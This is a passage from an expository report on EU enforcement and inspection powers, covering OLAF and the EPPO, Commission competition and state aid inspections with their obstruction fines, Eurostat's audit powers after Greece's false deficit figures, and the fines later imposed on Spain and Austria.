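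The best evidence on national assistance is the Commission's 2017 evaluation, which describes the law before the amendment and draws on a questionnaire about spot checks that OLAF sent to the member states in 2015. In about half of the states, national authorities could use coercive powers to support OLAF. In the others they could do so only in cases about EU revenue, such as customs duties, only in cases about spending, or not at all. Whether OLAF could get police help when a company refused a spot check therefore depended on the country.

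Access to electronic evidence varied as much. In about a third of the states, administrative inspectors had no access to electronic communications, so OLAF had none either. In another third, a court or a separate authority had to grant access. In the rest, inspectors either could obtain access themselves or needed the company's agreement.

OLAF's national contact offices, which became compulsory in 2013, also varied, although both sides thought they had improved cooperation. A 2016 OLAF survey found that more than 80% were small services with only one central office, and that almost a third had their own investigative powers. Some opposed any alignment of their powers.

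The evaluation as a whole should be treated with caution. Its consultants could not see individual case files, for confidentiality reasons, so they could not connect a particular failure to a particular country's rules. About a third of the people who answered their survey worked for OLAF. The questionnaire results are harder to dismiss because they record what governments reported about their own law.

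On average, only about half of the cases that OLAF sent to national prosecutors led to an indictment, and this rate also varied widely between countries. OLAF attributed this mainly to the rules of evidence. In states that do not admit reports by administrative inspectors in criminal trials, prosecutors could not use OLAF's reports as evidence. Prosecutors in various countries repeated the entire investigation, sometimes until the time limit for prosecution had passed. The 2020 law requires civil and administrative courts to accept an OLAF report once they have verified that it is authentic, but whether a criminal court can accept one still depends on national law.

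Several national authorities and EU departments thought that OLAF often overestimated the sums to recover, and some reported factual mistakes or conclusions that did not match the evidence. A prosecutor may therefore drop an OLAF case because of its flaws rather than to obstruct it.

### Why OLAF can only recommend

OLAF ends an investigation with a report and, usually, recommendations to recover money, open criminal proceedings, discipline an official or change a procedure. Nobody has to follow them, partly because of the treaty article under which the EU set up OLAF in 1999. The article allowed common measures against fraud, but until the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, those measures could not concern the application of national criminal law or the national administration of justice. The EU therefore could not have made OLAF a prosecutor in 1999.

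The other reason is that the power to reclaim money belongs to whoever paid it out. A Commission department can demand back a grant it awarded, and a national agency can demand back a farm subsidy it paid. These bodies hold the contract, know the rules of the programme and must defend the decision in court. When OLAF examines customs fraud, it addresses its recommendations to the member state that should have collected the duty, so the government whose customs service failed also decides how hard to pursue the money.

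One argument for denying OLAF binding powers is that an office with police-like access inside the institutions and the power to punish what it found would need far stronger judicial control. But this also makes OLAF harder to hold to account. In 2004, Belgian police searched the home and office of the German journalist Hans-Martin Tillack after OLAF wrote to the Belgian authorities that it suspected him of bribing an official for documents. An EU court dismissed his challenge to the letter in 2006 because the letter was not binding. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2007 that the search had violated his freedom of expression, but the ruling was against Belgium, not OLAF. Since the 2020 amendment, people under investigation can complain to an independent controller about their procedural rights.

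### What the recommendations bring in

In 2025 OLAF closed 209 investigations, opened 254 and recommended the recovery of €597 million (OLAF, 2026). OLAF says its investigations also prevented €18 million of improper spending. The new investigations came out of more than 1,140 reports of fraud and irregularities (Wahl, 2026, *The OLAF Report 2025*). For scale, 13,010 irregularities totalling €2.1 billion were recorded across the EU in 2025, according to Politis' *EU Plans New Strategy to Protect Budget From Fraud*.

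The amounts OLAF recommends recovering are a poor guide to how much money is recovered. From 2012 to 2016 it recommended recovering about €3.1 billion, while the responsible bodies recovered about €800 million. The two figures do not cover the same cases, because recovery takes years and some companies go bankrupt first, but delay alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap over five years.

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, gives more recent figures in *EU bodies fighting fraud* (Special Report 26/2025). OLAF opened 564 investigations into allegations it had registered between 2022 and 2024. By the end of 2024 it had recommended recovering €615 million in these cases. Of that, €23 million (under 4%) had been recovered, though many of the recommendations were only months old.

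The result looks much better if older cases are included. Between 2022 and 2024 the EU recovered €4.5 billion on OLAF's recommendations in cases registered since 2008, with €3.4 billion coming from a single case and about €1.1 billion from all the others.

The auditors do not name that case, but it almost certainly concerns Chinese clothes and shoes imported through the United Kingdom. In 2017 OLAF concluded that British customs had let importers declare the goods at implausibly low values, and estimated the lost duties at almost €2 billion. The British government disputed this and did not pay. The Commission used the infringement procedure to get the money. It sued in 2019 and largely won at the Court of Justice in March 2022, and the United Kingdom, by then outside the EU, paid with interest five years after OLAF's findings.

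### OLAF and the European prosecutors

Since June 2021 the EPPO has also investigated fraud against the EU budget. OLAF carries out administrative investigations in all member states, including those outside the EPPO. The Court of Auditors examined how the two bodies worked together from 2022 to 2024. It found that their mandates were clear and did not overlap, but that they exchanged information poorly.

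EU institutions must report suspected fraud to both OLAF and the EPPO, which keep separate registers with no common case number. Before opening an investigation, OLAF is supposed to ask the EPPO whether prosecutors are already looking at the same people or projects, a query known as "hit/no-hit". OLAF made no such query in 314 of its 564 investigations. In nearly all of these, it explained that the EPPO had sent it the case, had already declined it, or had no remit over it. The auditors still thought the system gave too little protection against parallel investigations. In four cases OLAF asked only after it had begun investigating, on average a year late.

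When OLAF suspected a crime, it took 68 days on average to assess the case, against a legal limit of two months, and the longest assessment took 256 days. Filing the formal crime report with the EPPO then took another 17 days on average. During that time a suspect may be moving money, and the prosecutors, who could have asked for an asset freeze, may not know the case exists.

The EPPO passed even less information to OLAF. It dropped 681 investigations that OLAF might have taken up, and told OLAF about 33 of them. Prosecutors often drop a criminal case only because they cannot prove intent, and the money may still be owed. OLAF can also run an administrative inquiry alongside a criminal one, so that the EU can recover money or blacklist a company without waiting years for a verdict. OLAF did this in about 2% of the EPPO's investigations. By the end of 2024 it had finished 17 of these parallel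 inquiries, in which it recommended recovering a total of €42 million.

The EPPO has good reasons for secrecy, since a leak could prompt suspects to destroy evidence. Neither OLAF nor the EPPO can search the other's register. Katarína Kaszasová, the member of the Court of Auditors who led the audit, said this is because both are independent and work under different data protection rules, which are stricter for the EPPO (The Brussels Times' *EU auditors criticize anti-fraud bodies for inefficient co-operation*). Neither body gave the auditors access to its case system, so they worked from extracts that the two had prepared.

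The auditors recommended that a shared system send every allegation to one central repository by the end of 2028. They also asked the Commission to measure how much money returns to the budget after a court judgment, which it had been unable to do. By the end of 2026, they wanted it to analyse why some countries report far more suspected fraud than others relative to the EU money they handle. A low reporting rate might mean little fraud or little effort to find it, and the Commission had never checked which.

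### The review of the anti-fraud bodies

The Commission had opened a wider review on 16 July 2025 with a white paper, a consultation document that precedes any legislation. The review covers OLAF, the EPPO, the police and judicial agencies Europol and Eurojust, the new anti-money-laundering authority, the Court of Auditors and a planned EU customs authority. BETKONEXT (2026), an EU-funded research project on fraud, lists four areas for reform, which are prevention, detection through shared data and AI, investigation and prosecution, and the recovery of money. According to its policy brief of July 2026, the Commission was expected to announce the outcome of the review before the end of the year.

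OLAF wants to keep its place in the new arrangement. It proposes in its *Policy developments* to automate the hit/no-hit check and to pool investigators and technology with the other bodies. It also argues, in the foreword to its annual report, that prosecutions alone cannot repair the system, because citizens also want the money back. Cavigneaux (2026), in *Die Reform der EU-Betrugsbekämpfungsarchitektur*, a paper for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, argues instead for a stronger focus on organised crime.

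On 18 September 2026 the Commission adopted its evaluation of OLAF's regulation, which concluded that the law remains "broadly fit for purpose", with some room for improvement (OLAF (2026)). The Commission was judging the law of one of its own departments, and its verdict is in some tension with the auditors' finding that OLAF learned of only one in twenty of the cases that the prosecutors dropped. Its 2017 evaluation was also favourable overall, and legislators substantially amended the regulation three years later. OLAF expects that legislators might revise its regulation together with those of some of its partner bodies, which would let them set rules for exchanging information in both OLAF's law and the EPPO's. However, because the legal bases differ, a majority can amend OLAF's regulation, while changes to the EPPO's need the agreement of every participating government.

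## 2002 to 2026: stronger competition inspections

OLAF still cannot fine a company that turns its investigators away. The Commission's competition department has had that power since 1962, but Regulation 17 capped the fine for refusing an inspection at 5,000 units of account. The Council adopted Regulation 1/2003 on 16 December 2002. From 1 May 2004, it tied the fine to turnover and gave inspectors several new rights. The same law ended a Commission monopoly that had kept national regulators in a minor role.

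### What the national authorities got

Under Regulation 17, companies notified their agreements to the Commission to seek exemption from the EU ban. Only the Commission could grant exemptions, which depended on an agreement's benefits outweighing its harm. By 1967 more than 37,000 cases had piled up. Few of them mattered much, since no secret cartel would report itself. The system also hindered national regulators, who could apply the ban but not the exemption, so a company could stall a national case by filing a notification.

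Regulation 1/2003 abolished notification. National authorities and courts now apply EU competition law in full, including the exemption, and authorities must apply it whenever conduct may affect trade between member states. But a national authority may not contradict a Commission decision on the same conduct, and it must tell the Commission at least 30 days before it orders a company to stop an infringement, so that the Commission has time to take over the case.

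The main resistance came from Germany. In 1999 its Monopolies Commission, which advises the federal government, argued that cartels would escape control more easily if agreements no longer needed advance approval. Germany could not have blocked the law alone, because the Council needed only a qualified majority. The reform gave national regulators more authority. In its first ten years they took more than 650 decisions under EU competition law, compared with about 120 by the European Commission.

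National authorities' inspection powers still varied widely, and in 2019 an EU directive set a minimum. Every authority must be able to reach any data that the inspected company can access. It must also be able to summon people for interviews, a power the Commission lacks.

### An inspection from start to finish

The Commission orders surprise inspections in only a handful of cases a year. In 2023 these included cases involving fragrances, energy drinks, synthetic turf, construction chemicals and medical devices. In a single case, inspectors can visit several companies in several countries on the same morning. Not every case needs a visit, and EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024) gives a total of 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, or about eleven a year.

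Suppose a glue manufacturer confesses to a cartel in return for immunity and names two competitors. The Commission adopts an inspection decision for each competitor. Article 20 keeps Regulation 17's duties to consult the national authority and to state the subject and purpose of the inspection. The decision must also give the start date, the penalties for obstruction and the company's right to challenge it in court. The Commission must have some evidence, but does not have to set it out in the decision. In January 2024 the Commission inspected tyre makers. Michelin challenged its inspection decision, and in July 2025 the General Court annulled part of it because the Commission had too little evidence for one of the periods the decision covered.

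The officials arrive with national colleagues and hand over the decision. The company may call a lawyer, but the officials will wait only a short time. They may then enter, examine records and take copies, as they could under Regulation 17. Regulation 1/2003 also lets them seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires, and ask any member of staff about facts or documents and record the answers.

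Much of the work is now digital. Officials ask the company's IT staff to block certain email accounts, then run search software over servers, laptops and phones, including private phones that employees use for work. They may not read confidential advice from an independent lawyer. If the company and the officials disagree about whether a document is protected, it can go into a sealed envelope until the dispute is settled. Advice from a company's own salaried lawyers is not protected, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2010 in a case brought by the chemical company Akzo Nobel.

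Most inspections last a few days. If the officials have not finished by then, they can copy the remaining data, take it to Brussels under seal, and open it there in the presence of the company's lawyers. The cable maker Nexans objected to this, but the Court approved it in 2020. The company keeps its originals and gets a list of what the officials copied. Once the officials have selected the data they need, they wipe the company's data from their equipment.

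The Commission may use what it collects only for the purpose stated in the inspection decision. The Court enforced this limit in a case brought by Deutsche Bahn, the German railway. Before inspecting the company in March 2011 over electricity prices for trains, the Commission had told its officials about a separate complaint concerning one of the railway's subsidiaries. The officials came across documents on that subject, and the Commission ordered two further inspections. In 2015 the Court annulled both because the advance briefing made the discovery closer to an undeclared search than a chance find.

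Article 21 covers other premises, including the homes of directors and staff. The Commission needs a national judge's permission and a reasonable suspicion that records relevant to a serious infringement are there. Inspectors may examine and copy records, but they may not seal anything or question residents. The Commission used this power in 2007 while investigating a cartel in marine hoses, the pipes that carry oil between tankers and storage.

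### What a judge may ask

Eight weeks before the Council adopted the regulation, the Court of Justice explained what the Hoechst limits on national judges meant in practice. The case concerned Roquette Frères, a French starch company that the Commission suspected of belonging to a cartel in sodium gluconate, an industrial chemical. In September 1998 a judge in Lille authorised the use of force in case the company resisted a search. It did not resist, but it appealed against the authorisation. French law required a judge to check that a search was justified, and the Lille judge had seen no evidence. France's highest civil and criminal court asked the Court of Justice whether he should have seen some.

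In its judgment of 22 October 2002, the Court held that the judge could not demand the Commission's evidence, but it required the Commission to justify its request. The judge may ask the Commission to describe the suspected infringement and the market, explain how the company is thought to be involved, and indicate what the inspectors are looking for. The Commission must also give detailed explanations showing that its file contains solid evidence for its suspicion. If it wants the authorisation as a precaution, it must say why the inspection might otherwise fail.

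A judge who finds the Commission's explanation inadequate may not reject the application outright, as the Frankfurt court did in 1987. The judge must first promptly ask for more detail, and can refuse only if the answer is still inadequate. Article 20(8) of Regulation 1/2003 put the core of this rule into law.

The Court withheld the file because many cartel cases depend on informants, and passing their statements around local courts could expose them. So the judge has to take the Commission's word for what the file contains, and a mistake may stand for years. In February 2017 the Commission inspected the French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché after interviews with their suppliers. It had not properly recorded those interviews, but the Court did not annul the inspection decisions on that ground until March 2023.

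### The price of obstruction

Under Article 23, the 1% ceiling on fines for refusing an inspection also applies to producing incomplete records, giving misleading answers or breaking a seal. The Commission has imposed such fines sparingly.

In May 2006 Commission officials inspecting the energy company E.ON Energie in Munich locked documents in a room overnight and put a plastic seal across the door. The next morning the word "VOID" was visible on the seal, which happens when someone peels the film away. E.ON suggested vibrations, damp air and a cleaning product as causes. The Commission could not show that anyone had entered the room or taken anything, but in January 2008 it fined E.ON €38 million, about 0.14% of the company's turnover. The courts held that the Commission did not need to show either, and E.ON lost its final appeal in 2012.

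Later fines were smaller. The French water group Suez Environnement paid €8 million in 2011 after a subsidiary broke a seal. The Czech energy group EPH paid €2.5 million in 2012 after staff reopened a blocked email account and diverted incoming messages away from the inspectors. In March 2023 a senior employee of International Flavors & Fragrances learned that an inspection had begun and deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. Commission officials noticed, and the company helped to recover the messages. In June 2024 the Commission fined it €15.9 million, after a 50% reduction for cooperating.

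These sums look low next to the fine for the cartel itself, which has a ceiling ten times higher. A company that expects its documents to prove the cartel might gain by destroying them and paying the obstruction fine. The Commission can reduce this incentive by raising the cartel fine. In 2007 it added 30% to Sony's fine in a professional videotape case because, during the inspection, one employee had refused to answer questions and another had shredded documents. But the Commission can raise the cartel fine only if enough evidence survives to prove the cartel.

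The same inspection model now extends beyond competition law. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation of 2022, which covers companies that receive money from non-EU governments, gives the Commission similar powers and sets a similar fine. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission sent formal objections to the owner of the shopping platform Temu over an unannounced inspection in Ireland in December 2025. The Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to hand over information about its IT systems, its EU organisation and certain business records.

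### When the suspect is a government

The department that runs these inspections also enforces the EU's state aid rules, which forbid governments to give companies subsidies that distort trade between member states, unless the Commission approves. In these cases the suspected rule-breaker is a member state, and inspectors have a narrower right to visit.

Regulation 2015/1589 allows on-site visits only when the Commission has approved an individual subsidy and has serious doubts about whether the government is keeping to the terms. The government may comment first. It then receives written notice naming the officials and may send its own people along. The officials can enter the premises of the company that got the money and examine its books, but the regulation gives them no right to enter the ministry that paid it. They cannot use a visit to look for subsidies that a government never declared.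 The Commission can fine companies, but not governments, for misleading answers in these cases.

The difference probably arose because ministers were more willing to allow surprise visits to companies than to their own governments. The voting rule does not explain it, because both regulations needed only a qualified majority in the Council.

The Commission can police subsidies without inspections because the law puts the burden on the government. A state must notify the Commission of a planned subsidy and wait for approval, and a subsidy paid without approval is unlawful from the start. If a government does not answer questions, the Commission can formally order it to provide the information, and then decide on the information available. It can also order the government to recover the money with interest. In the largest such case, the Commission asked Ireland for the tax rulings the country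 had given Apple, and in September 2024 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's order that Ireland collect about €13 billion from the company.

This method suits subsidies, which usually leave records in budgets, tax files and company accounts. It would be much less effective against conduct that leaves no record outside the state's control.

### A state outside the EU

Governments outside the EU have no duty of sincere cooperation. In September 2011 Commission officials inspected gas companies in several member states, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe, as part of an inquiry into Gazprom, the Russian state-controlled exporter. The Commission suspected Gazprom of dividing up national markets and charging unfair prices, and it opened formal proceedings on 4 September 2012.

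A week later President Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 1285, which barred companies on Russia's list of strategic enterprises, and their subsidiaries, from giving information to foreign authorities without the Russian government's consent. The companies also needed consent to change certain contracts or sell foreign assets at a foreign authority's demand. Officials had to refuse consent if the action could harm Russia's economic interests.

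The decree could not hide the documents that inspectors had copied inside the EU a year earlier, or the contracts held by Gazprom's European customers. The Commission sent formal charges in April 2015, and the case ended in May 2018 with binding commitments and no fine. Gazprom agreed to let customers resell gas across borders and to give some of them a way to bring their prices into line with Western European markets. It is hard to know how much the decree influenced that outcome, since the Commission often accepts commitments from companies that no government is protecting. Gazprom probably negotiated because it depended on European sales.

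Similar disputes have since arisen over data. In April 2024 the Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. It demanded staff emails held on servers in China. Nuctech replied that handing them over would break Chinese law, and asked the General Court to suspend the demand. The court's president refused in August 2024.

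### The revision of Regulation 1/2003

The most disputed part of the current reform also concerns where a company keeps its records. The Commission began evaluating Regulation 1/2003 in March 2022 and published the results in September 2024. It concluded that the law had largely worked, but that its tools were, in the words of the European Commission's *EU Antitrust procedural rules*, "designed for paper-based investigations". Officials who arrive at a head office today may find few papers or employees there, and the relevant messages may be on phones in other cities.

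In July 2025 the European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025) set out three possible new powers, which could be combined:

- The Commission could order a company to preserve digital and physical information, without inspecting it.
- It could inspect all of a company's business records wherever they are stored, without having to enter any premises.
- It could summon people and question them.

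Each of these powers would close a gap, but each has drawbacks. An interview outside an inspection currently requires the person's consent. A power to summon individuals would remove that requirement, but it raises the question of self-incrimination, especially in countries where people can go to prison for running a cartel. A preservation order warns the suspect, so it would be most useful against companies that already know about the investigation, or alongside a surprise visit. If inspections were remote, companies could no longer see who is searching and what they are taking, and there would be more conflicts with foreign law of the kind Nuctech raised.

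Responses differed roughly according to whether the respondent would conduct searches or be subject to them. The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), a presentation to the member states, reported 82 submissions, including 21 from national competition authorities, 29 from companies and business associations, and 17 from law firms or lawyers' associations. The national authorities supported all three powers, which is unsurprising, since the 2019 directive already requires their governments to give them the power to summon people and wide access to data. Other respondents generally wanted safeguards to accompany any new power, and some raised the protection of lawyers' advice. The Commission's February 2026 summary reported "broad support" for more effective investigations, but MLex's *Revising keystone antitrust law gets 'broad support,' EU Commission says* (2026) noted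 mixed views on preservation orders and remote inspections.

The Commission planned to publish its proposal to revise Regulation 1/2003 in the third quarter of 2026, consult the European Parliament until mid-2027, and have the Council adopt the law in 2027 or 2028. At the start of September, Le Beuve (2026), in *Lookahead*, still expected the proposal by the end of that month, but it seems to have been delayed. On 21 November, the Commission's competition newsroom listed the new guidelines on abuse of market power, which were due in the same quarter, but not the proposal. The newsroom does not list everything, though it would probably include a proposal of this size.

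No single government can block the reform, because it is based on Article 103 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires only a qualified majority in the Council and consultation of Parliament. But unless the timetable speeds up, inspectors will probably work under the 2003 rules until at least 2028.

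## 2004 to 2018: auditing governments' own deficit figures

Governments let EU officials examine the accounts behind their budget statistics after Greece had twice reported false deficits, but they have kept state aid inspectors out of their ministries.

The EU treaties limit a government's yearly deficit to 3% of national output (GDP) and its debt to 60%. Under the excessive deficit procedure, the Council can fine euro countries that persistently exceed these limits. Twice a year each government reports its figures to Eurostat, the Commission's statistics office, which checks and publishes them. Eurostat relies on data from national statistics offices, which in turn rely on ministries, regions, hospitals and social security funds. A government near the 3% limit has an interest in reporting a lower deficit.

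### Greece's first revision and the 2005 request

Eurostat publicly doubted the Greek figures in March 2004, the month Greece elected a new government. By September the new government had raised the reported deficit for 2003 from 1.7% of GDP to 4.6%. In November Eurostat reported that Greece had failed to follow the accounting rules for years. The Greek finance minister admitted that the country had joined the euro in 2001 on false figures, as Staunton reported in *EU finance ministers discuss reform of stability pact*.

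Joaquín Almunia, the economy commissioner, proposed in October that Eurostat get stronger powers to audit national accounts. According to Agence Europe's *No consensus on coordinated action in response to high oil prices* (2004), Germany's finance minister, Hans Eichel, called the idea absurd, arguing that other countries should not suffer when one breaks the rules. Austria's finance minister, Karl-Heinz Grasser, wanted sanctions for countries that sent false data on purpose.

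Eichel probably had a domestic reason. Germany expected a deficit of 3.7% in 2004, and in September 2005, with the new law still pending, his spokesperson said that Berlin regarded Eurostat's calculations of the German deficit as an opinion (Agence Europe's *Battle of figures between Eurostat and German finance minister on country's deficit* (2005)). Committees of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's regional governments, recommended that Eurostat's checks reach only the central statistics office, which would have kept inspectors out of the regions' own finance departments (the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2005)).

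Even the Commission's request, published in March 2005 as its *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 3605/93* (2005), stopped short of an audit in the strict sense. Eurostat would add regular "in-depth monitoring visits" in every member state to its existing meetings with statisticians, and governments would have to give it whatever information it requested to assess their data. Like governments, a committee of the European Parliament wanted less than this. It thought that in-depth visits should be for cases of "grave doubts", according to the European Parliament's *Fiscal statistics* (2005).

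The Council adopted a weaker version on 12 December 2005. Under *Council Regulation (EC) No 2103/2005* (2005), the in-depth visits became "methodological visits", which Eurostat could make only if it saw substantial risks or potential problems with a country's data. The visits were limited to the "purely statistical domain" and to the authorities that reported the deficit, though other services had to supply supporting documents. Governments had to give Eurostat only the information "strictly necessary" to check compliance with the accounting rules.

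The same regulation gave Eurostat a legal basis for publishing a reservation about a country's figures, or for replacing them with its own, as long as it warned the government three working days ahead. But Eurostat had little means of finding out what the correct figures were.

### Four years with the weaker powers

Eurostat made methodological visits only to Greece in these years. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions, recounted this history in 2011 after a Greek citizen complained that Eurostat should have caught the false figures. After a visit in June 2006, Eurostat and Greece agreed on an action plan. Greece carried it out, and by the end of 2007 the Commission had closed its infringement case over the earlier misreporting. Eurostat noted that the plan mostly concerned accounting methods and did not address political interference.

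Between 2005 and 2009 Greece reported its figures ten times, and Eurostat expressed reservations five times. Eurostat accepted the reports of October 2008 and April 2009 only after stepping in to correct mistakes, and the corrections raised the reported deficit both times. On 21 October 2009, less than three weeks after an election that again changed the government, Greece raised its 2008 deficit figure from the 5.0% of GDP that Eurostat had validated to 7.7%, and its forecast for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%.

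The Ombudsman found no maladministration, because Eurostat had used its powers diligently and had plausibly argued that they did not include auditing. Walter Radermacher, Eurostat's director-general, said that member states had withheld the tools that could have prevented the crisis, as Stol.it reported in *EU-Statistikamt Hinweise auf Krise in Griechenland lange ignoriert*.

Auditors with access to Greece's ledgers might have found missing spending earlier, and earlier news might have meant less panic. But the jump in the 2009 deficit forecast also reflected the recession and overspending in an election year, which no audit of past accounts would have stopped. Other governments also had reason to distrust the Greek figures well before 2009, because Eurostat had been publishing its doubts since 2004.

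### What governments granted in 2010

In January 2010, Almunia said of the powers he had requested five years earlier, "We didn't get it," according to The Irish Times' *Finance ministers want to give EU power to audit Greek statistics*. He planned to make the same proposal again, and the Commission did so in February. On 2 May, the euro countries and the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend Greece €110 billion. Finance ministers accepted the new powers on 8 June, and the Council adopted *Council Regulation (EU) No 679/2010* (2010) on 26 July.

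Eurostat still makes regular "dialogue visits" to every member state, in which it goes through the reported data with national statisticians. A methodological visit remains exceptional and needs a clearly identified, significant risk. The regulation gives five examples:

- frequent and large revisions that the government does not properly explain
- requested information that does not arrive in the agreed time, without a good reason
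- an unexplained change of sources or methods that materially affects the figures
- an unresolved dispute over method that has led to reservations on two reports in a row
- persistent and unusually large unexplained gaps between the deficit and the growth in debt

Before a visit, Eurostat must inform a committee of statisticians and central bankers, and the Commission should explain its reasons to senior finance officials from the member states. During the visit, Eurostat's staff may see the accounts of every central, regional and local government body and of the social security funds, down to individual transactions, as well as the accounts of companies and other bodies that count as part of government. They may also go to any service that directly or indirectly helps to produce the accounts, which the committees in the Bundesrat had tried to prevent.

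Ministers also cut the Commission's text. The *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 479/2009* (2010) asked for the Commission to have access to all the information it requested, at any time, but ministers kept the "strictly necessary" limit of 2005 except during methodological visits. Governments can choose whether to lend national accountants to the inspection teams. Ministers dropped a duty to adopt "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" measures to hold officials accountable for what they report. In a European Parliament debate in June 2010, Othmar Karas wanted Eurostat to be able to check at any time without prior approval, and Sharon Bowles worried that the new conditions would rule out early intervention.

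The 2010 regulation did not let Eurostat force entry or impose fines for obstruction. If a finance ministry refused access, Eurostat could publish a reservation about the country's figures, and the Commission could start an infringement case. The reservation may be the greater threat to a government that has to borrow, because its lenders also read it.

### Did governments refuse and then grant the same thing?

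Olli Rehn, Almunia's successor, told the Parliament that member states had rejected the proposal in 2005 and that "times have changed". In the texts, the reversal is less clear-cut than he suggested.

| | Commission's request, 2005 | Law of 2005 | Commission's request, 2010 | Law of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Eurostat may make an in-depth visit | Regularly, in every state | Where it sees substantial risks or potential problems | In exceptional cases, where it has clearly identified significant risks or problems | As requested, with five examples |
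| Where it may go | Services involved in producing the accounts | Authorities that report the deficit | Those authorities and all services involved in producing the accounts | As requested |
| What it may see during a visit | Documents that justify the figures, and any information it requests | Documents that justify the figures, within the "purely statistical domain" | Accounts at every level of government | As requested, with small cuts |
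| What it may see at other times | Any information it requests | "Strictly necessary" statistical information | Any information it requests | As in 2005 |

Governments granted part of the 2005 request at the time. In 2010 the Commission no longer asked for the power to make regular in-depth visits to every member state, and Eurostat has never had it. Instead, Eurostat gained deep access in 2010 to states already under suspicion, and most ministers who voted for this probably did not expect their own states to be among them. In the terms Roemer used about steel, these are checks based on suspicion, so a government and its lenders can infer from a visit that Eurostat distrusts the figures.

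Still, the two episodes are unusually similar, with the same office, the same country at fault and the same voting rule. Both laws rest on the same treaty provision, which requires only a qualified majority, so neither a veto nor its removal can explain why the results differed in 2005 and 2010. Germany's own deficit cannot explain much either, because in 2010 Germany and most other member states were over the 3% limit and still agreed to the law.

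Two other things had changed by 2010. The false figures of 2004 had embarrassed the other governments, but those of 2009 were followed by a rescue that the other euro countries had to fund. Governments had also tried the weaker visits on Greece, and the visits had failed. EUobserver's *EU-lidstaten nu wel voor meer bevoegdheden Eurostat* (2010) attributes the governments' change of position to the Greek revision and its effects on the whole euro area, which covers both changes. Two cases are too few to show whether the cost of the rescue or the failure of the visits mattered more, or whether either alone would have changed ministers' minds.

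### Fines on Spain and Austria

Since 13 December 2011, Regulation 1173/2011 has allowed the Council, on the Commission's recommendation, to fine a euro country up to 0.2% of its GDP for misrepresenting its deficit or debt, whether deliberately or through serious negligence. When the Commission finds serious indications of misreporting, it can investigate by requesting information, inspecting on site and accessing the accounts at every level of government. It must apply for a judge's authorisation where national law requires one.

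The standard fine is 5% of the false figures' effect on the deficit or the debt, whichever effect is larger. The Commission then adjusts it, for example according to how much the state cooperated.

Spain was the first country fined for misreporting its deficit. On 30 March 2012 it reported its deficits for the previous four years. On 17 May it told Eurostat that several regions had spent €4.5 billion more than it had declared, of which €1.9 billion belonged to Valencia. Eurostat visited Spain four times, and the Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2014. Investigators found that Valencia's regional audit office had approved accounts that left out health spending, although a separate regional court of auditors had pointed out the omission every year. The standard fine was €94.65 million. The Council cut it to €18.93 million in July 2015, partly because a single region was responsible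 and the national statisticians had cooperated.

Spain sued the Council, and the Court of Justice dismissed the case on 20 December 2017 (*Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 20 December 2017* (2017)). Spain had argued that it was being fined for conduct from before the regulation took effect. The Court answered that the offence was the false report of March 2012, not the earlier spending. Spain also objected that Eurostat officials had gathered material on their visits before the formal investigation opened, and that some of them then worked on the investigation. The Court did not accept that this showed bias or violated Spain's rights of defence. A government that Eurostat visits therefore has to expect that material gathered there may later support a fine.

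Austria's case also began in a region. In December 2012 a local scandal revealed that Salzburg's government had kept large financial transactions out of its reported accounts, which made Austria's debt look about €1.2 billion smaller than it was. Austria's statistics office knew of the affair for months before it told Eurostat. In May 2018 the Council fined Austria €26.82 million, a little under half the standard amount.

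EU inspections did not uncover the false figures in either case. Spain reported its own error and the Salzburg affair came to light within Austria, so Eurostat's visits established the extent of the misreporting and who was responsible. The fines were also small. Spain's was about 1% of the spending that Valencia had hidden, and about 1% of the legal maximum. The large discount for cooperation gives a government a reason to report a problem once it knows of one, but it is hard to tell how much this influenced Spain, which reported its error before anyone had paid a fine.

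### The official who corrected the Greek figures

Even with its new access, Eurostat still depended on whoever ran the national statistics office. In August 2010 Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had spent two decades at the International Monetary Fund, became head of ELSTAT, Greece's newly independent statistics authority. In November he reported a 2009 deficit of 15.4% of GDP, up from the 13.6% reported in April. Eurostat accepted the figure without reservation.

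His legal troubles began in 2011. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, he was accused mainly of inflating the 2009 deficit, a figure central to Greece's loss of market access and its request for a bailout, and of violating his duty by ignoring ELSTAT's procedures. Several Greek politicians made him a scapegoat for what followed.

Greek courts eventually cleared him of inflating the deficit, but they convicted him of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without a vote by ELSTAT's board. The conviction, which carried a two-year suspended sentence, became final in 2018.

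The conviction concerned procedure, and a court could in principle reach it without doubting the figures. But the European code for statistics offices makes the head of the office responsible for what it publishes, so that nobody can bargain over a deficit by vote. The case may also deter officials elsewhere who find that an earlier government hid spending, because domestic prosecutors spent years pursuing the man who corrected the figures.

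The EU could inspect Greece's accounts and vouch for Georgiou's work, but it had no say over a Greek criminal trial. Bruegel called forceful action by EU authorities on his case "long overdue". In 2015 the EU made it law that the head of a national statistics office alone decides on its methods and on the content and timing of its releases, but this came too late to cover what Georgiou did in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in March 2023 that Greece had denied him a fair trial, because its Supreme Court had not explained why it refused his request to put a question about the European statistics rules to the Court of Justice.

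## 2012 to 2026: the ECB as bank supervisor

Greece's false deficit figures cost other euro countries money, and so did Europe's banks. Governments gave the ECB much more control over banks than they had given Eurostat over their accounts. The ECB has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 4 November 2014, and it can read a bank's loan files or, in the worst case, withdraw its licence.

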